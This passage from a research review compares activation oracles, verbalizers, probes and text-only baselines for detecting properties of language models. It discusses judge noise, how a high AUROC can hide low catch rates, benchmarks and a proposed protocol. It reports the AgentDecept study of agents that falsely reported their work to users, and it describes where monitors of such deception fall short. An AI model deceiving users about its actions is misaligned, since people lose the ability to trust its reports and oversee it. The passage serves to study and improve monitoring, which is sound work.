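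The answer format matters because a probe always chooses from a list. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, gave four oracles the same advantage by scoring each of 20 candidate words as the answer. Accuracy rose from 22–43 percent to 53–65 percent. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers named none of the candidates, and many were generic words such as "secret" or "password". An oracle that answers in free text can therefore lose to a probe even when it has extracted the right word from the activations.

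A fair comparison also gives each method the same option to abstain. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the secret-word answers on which repeated samples agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3 percent, but the filter discarded around 60 percent of the correct answers, leaving about 18 correct answers per 100 cases, down from 47. A probe can also abstain when its score is close to the threshold, so accuracies should be compared at the same share of cases answered.

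Measuring agreement takes ten answers per case, and a fair comparison should count them. One answer is sometimes enough to get a confidence score. Torrielli and colleagues found that the probability the oracle gave to its answer separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as agreement among 20 samples did. Asking the oracle how confident it was did not work, and one oracle wrote "100" nearly every time. Tillman and Mossing organised their comparison of probes by whether the operator has the resources to run an extra prompt for each text and whether they have the resources to train an SAE. Studies of verbalizers could likewise report the best score at each of several levels of compute per transcript.

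### Floors and ceilings from text

A text-only baseline means different things on different tasks. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, separates facts that the transcript settles, such as what the user asked about, from facts about the model's processing, such as why it chose an answer. Let Y be a fact of the first kind, T the transcript, h an activation and z a description written from h. If I(Y; X) measures how much X reveals about Y, then

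I(Y; z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T).

Each step can lose information about the transcript but can't add any, so on tasks about the transcript, a verbalizer can beat a particular reader of the text but not an ideal one. This limit doesn't apply to facts about the model's processing, because they also depend on the model's weights, which a reader of the transcript doesn't know.

Denamganaï also measures a floor. He gave a language model one true account of a conversation and several false ones that changed a detail or two, and had it rank them using a verbalizer's output. He then repeated the test with evidence that belonged to other conversations. In the tests with the transcript, this mismatched evidence still gave an AUROC of 0.60, because the accounts themselves gave something away. He therefore reports

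gain = (AUROC − floor) / (1 − floor).

With a floor of 0.60, an AUROC of 0.65 is a gain of only 12.5 percent of the distance to a perfect score. NLA descriptions gave gains of 12 percent for a Qwen model and about 25 percent for a Gemma model, while the transcript gave 92 to 100 percent. An activation oracle's answers gave 19 percent, but the oracle received one generic request and no questions about the details in dispute.

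For a fact about processing, he tested whether each method could detect that a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. He got the true label by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe recovered this information from the activations of both models, but language models that read the output of the NLA, the oracle or the logit lens recovered little of it. The probe was trained on labelled examples, and we don't know how much of the gap would remain if the verbalizers had them too.

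The text-only baseline has to receive all the text the target model received. Ivanova and colleagues warn that if researchers hide the beginning of a chain of thought from a monitor, a probe can outperform the monitor by picking up traces of the hidden text in later activations. Another good control is to keep the text constant and change the model, as Torrielli and colleagues did when they ran NLAs on three Taboo models with different secret words.

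### Judges that make mistakes

A program can score a probe, but someone has to interpret free text, and researchers usually leave this to a language model. Bauer and colleagues call such judges noisy, and even with a detailed rubric they struggled to get one to tell good oracle answers from bad. If a judge marks a fraction e of answers wrongly, at random, a tool with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of

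e + (1 − 2e)a.

With e = 0.1, tools that are right 90 and 70 percent of the time appear to be right 82 and 66 percent of the time. The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, and a small study could miss it.

A judge's errors can change the ranking if they depend on a tool's style. When Bauer and colleagues trained their oracle to be more specific, the judge at first counted more hallucinations. They attribute this to specific claims being easier to mark as false. A vague tool can look more truthful for the same reason. Researchers can check a judge by mixing in answers whose correct grade they already know, as Sood did with planted words, and reporting how often the judge grades those correctly.

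### Why a high AUROC can mislead

AUROC avoids the problem that some oracles tend to answer "No", but it can hide a worse one. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do everyday tasks in simulated apps under pressure to cut corners, then compared the agents' reports to the user with what the agents had done. They ran the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained linear probes on its activations. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 transcripts with false claims and 295 without.

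| Target false positive rate | False claims caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

There is no contradiction between the high AUROC and the 18.9 percent. At any threshold, every missed positive scores below every falsely flagged negative, so all of those pairs are in the wrong order. Therefore

(1 − TPR) × FPR ≤ 1 − AUROC.

With an AUROC of 0.979, the false positive rate multiplied by the fraction of positives the probe misses can't exceed 0.021. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, that product is only 0.01 even if the probe misses every positive, so the AUROC doesn't guarantee that the probe catches any. At 5 percent, it guarantees that the probe catches at least 58 percent of positives.

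The exact figures are uncertain. With 7 of 37 caught, the 95 percent confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 10 to 34 percent. Zhang and colleagues also set the false positive rate per turn but counted catches per transcript. Transcripts in the benchmark average 16 turns, each of which could trigger a false alarm, so the false positive rate per transcript may exceed the target. A language model judge assigned the labels, so the AUROC measures agreement with that judge.

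*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a similar gap for monitors that combine activations with an agent's observable behavior. Two of them had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 but caught only 64 and 72 percent of positives at thresholds meant to keep false positives to 5 percent, short of the 80 percent the researchers had required in advance. Adding activations to the observable evidence still raised the share caught on new requests by 8 percentage points.

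This gets much worse when the events are rare. Suppose an operator screens 1,000,000 transcripts, 100 of them bad, with a detector that catches 20 percent of the bad ones at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

- The detector flags 0.20 × 100 = 20 bad transcripts.
- It also flags 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 harmless ones.

Only about one flag in 500 is correct. At five minutes per flag, people would need about 835 hours to review them all, and they would still miss the 80 bad transcripts that the probe didn't flag. A verbalizer could do this second review, but its AUROC on ordinary transcripts would be a poor guide to its performance here, because the 9,999 harmless transcripts it would review are the ones the probe wrongly flagged.

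To cut false alarms to about 100, the detector would need a false positive rate of 0.01 percent. If a detector flags none of n harmless transcripts, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its false positive rate is about 3/n, so a test to show a rate that low would need around 30,000 harmless transcripts without a single false alarm.

### What the existing benchmarks can decide

AObench, the benchmark that Bauer and colleagues built, can show which way of training an activation oracle works best. Its eleven tasks include naming a secret word, predicting the answer a model would give if interrupted, and noticing that the same tokens come from different contexts. The researchers adjust scores for chance, because 50 percent is worthless on a yes-or-no question but impressive when there are 20 options. A common formula is

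(score − chance) / (1 − chance),

which turns 75 percent on a yes-or-no question into 0.5. They gave each recipe the same amount of training data, and better question-and-answer data alone accounted for about a third of the rise from 0.244 to 0.435. But the ranking contains only oracles, so it can't show whether any of them beats a probe. Researchers could add probes to the sycophancy and backtracking tasks, but not to the one that grades how specific an answer is.

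Ivanova and colleagues did include probes in their testbed, and they set four criteria for a good task:

- It is objective, so another team could recreate nearly the same labels. If a model is about to pick a random number and picks 37, that one result doesn't show whether it was leaning towards low numbers. The researchers therefore ran the model many times from the same point.
- It is nontrivial, meaning that no general method already solves it on new data.
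- It is tractable, meaning that an ideal tool could solve it.
- It is free of confounders. For the task of predicting when reasoning will end, they balanced positives and negatives within each 500-token range of lengths.

These criteria suit a search for better methods but are less suitable for estimating how often activations help, because the second excludes tasks that a language model can solve by reading the text. The third is hard to check because when nearly every method is close to chance, as on the task of spotting unusual answers, the information may be hard to find or may not exist.

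AxBench can compare labelled detectors with SAE features on many concepts, with good controls, including a word-count baseline and misleading negatives. But it has a confounder, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training texts and the Gemma models under study wrote the negative ones. A trained detector could therefore partly learn to recognise the writer, which an SAE feature chosen by its published label can't do. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the misleading negatives in the test set, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Wu and colleagues had their prompted language model rate each concept from 0 to 2, and such a coarse scale produces many ties, which can lower an AUROC. They did not test any verbalizers.

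Auditing games can show whether a tool helps an agent find a planted problem. They can't easily separate the tool's quality from the agent's skill, and they provide little evidence about problems that arise in ordinary training. AuditBench's 56 models cover only 14 problem behaviors. The benchmark also accepts ten guesses per investigation without penalizing the wrong ones, although in a real audit someone would have to check them all.

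### A proposed protocol

A fair test would have one track for detecting named properties and another for discovering unnamed ones. In the detection track, every tool would get the same written description of the property, the same ordinary unlabelled transcripts and the same number of real labelled examples.

| Labelled examples | Linear and expressive probes | Verbalizers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Train on synthetic texts written from the description | Answer a question written from the description |
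| 10 | Add the real examples to the training data | Choose the wording and threshold |
| 100 | Also choose the layer and pooling method | Also choose the layer and number of activations |
| 1,000 | Retrain with full tuning | Fine-tune on the task |

The rest of the detection track would work as follows:

1. Record the activations once. Run one test in which every tool reads the same layer and tokens, and another in which each tool chooses from everything recorded.
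2. Allow each tool the same number of configurations, say 50, and the same computing budget for tuning. Choose between them on validation data and use the test data once.
3. Give a language model the full text, the same labels and the same tuning. Also run each verbalizer with activations from the wrong transcript, to measure how much it can guess.
4. Test on at least two new kinds of data without changing the thresholds. Then reset the thresholds with a small labelled sample, to show whether the ranking or only the threshold had failed.
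5. Report the AUROC, the share of positives caught at false positive rates of 1 and 0.1 percent per transcript, and the cost per transcript.

Comparing a verbalizer with several baselines would help explain a win. If it beats the linear probe but not an expressive probe on the same activations, its extra capacity is the likely reason. If it beats both probes but not the text-only model, an operator could get the same result from the transcript. The strongest evidence for verbalizers would be a win over all three baselines on new data with the same labels.

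The discovery track would use some models with hidden problems and some without, and participants would not know which were which. Each tool would produce written hypotheses, and a separate team would test them by changing the prompt, intervening on the activations or searching the training data. The score would be the number of distinct hypotheses confirmed per dollar spent, including the cost of testing the false ones.

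| Invented example | Cost of running the tool | Hypotheses | Cost of testing at $25 each | Confirmed | Cost per confirmed hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer | $200 | 40 | $1,000 | 4 | $300 |
| Black-box prompting | $50 | 10 | $250 | 3 | $100 |

Linear detectors could also be tested in this track. Wu and colleagues released labelled data for about 16,000 concepts and a trained direction for each, so an auditor could run all of these detectors and investigate any that are unusually active. The results should also list the problems that only one tool found. In the invented example, the verbalizer costs three times as much per confirmed hypothesis, but it would still be worth using if one of the four it confirmed revealed a serious fault that black-box prompting had missed.
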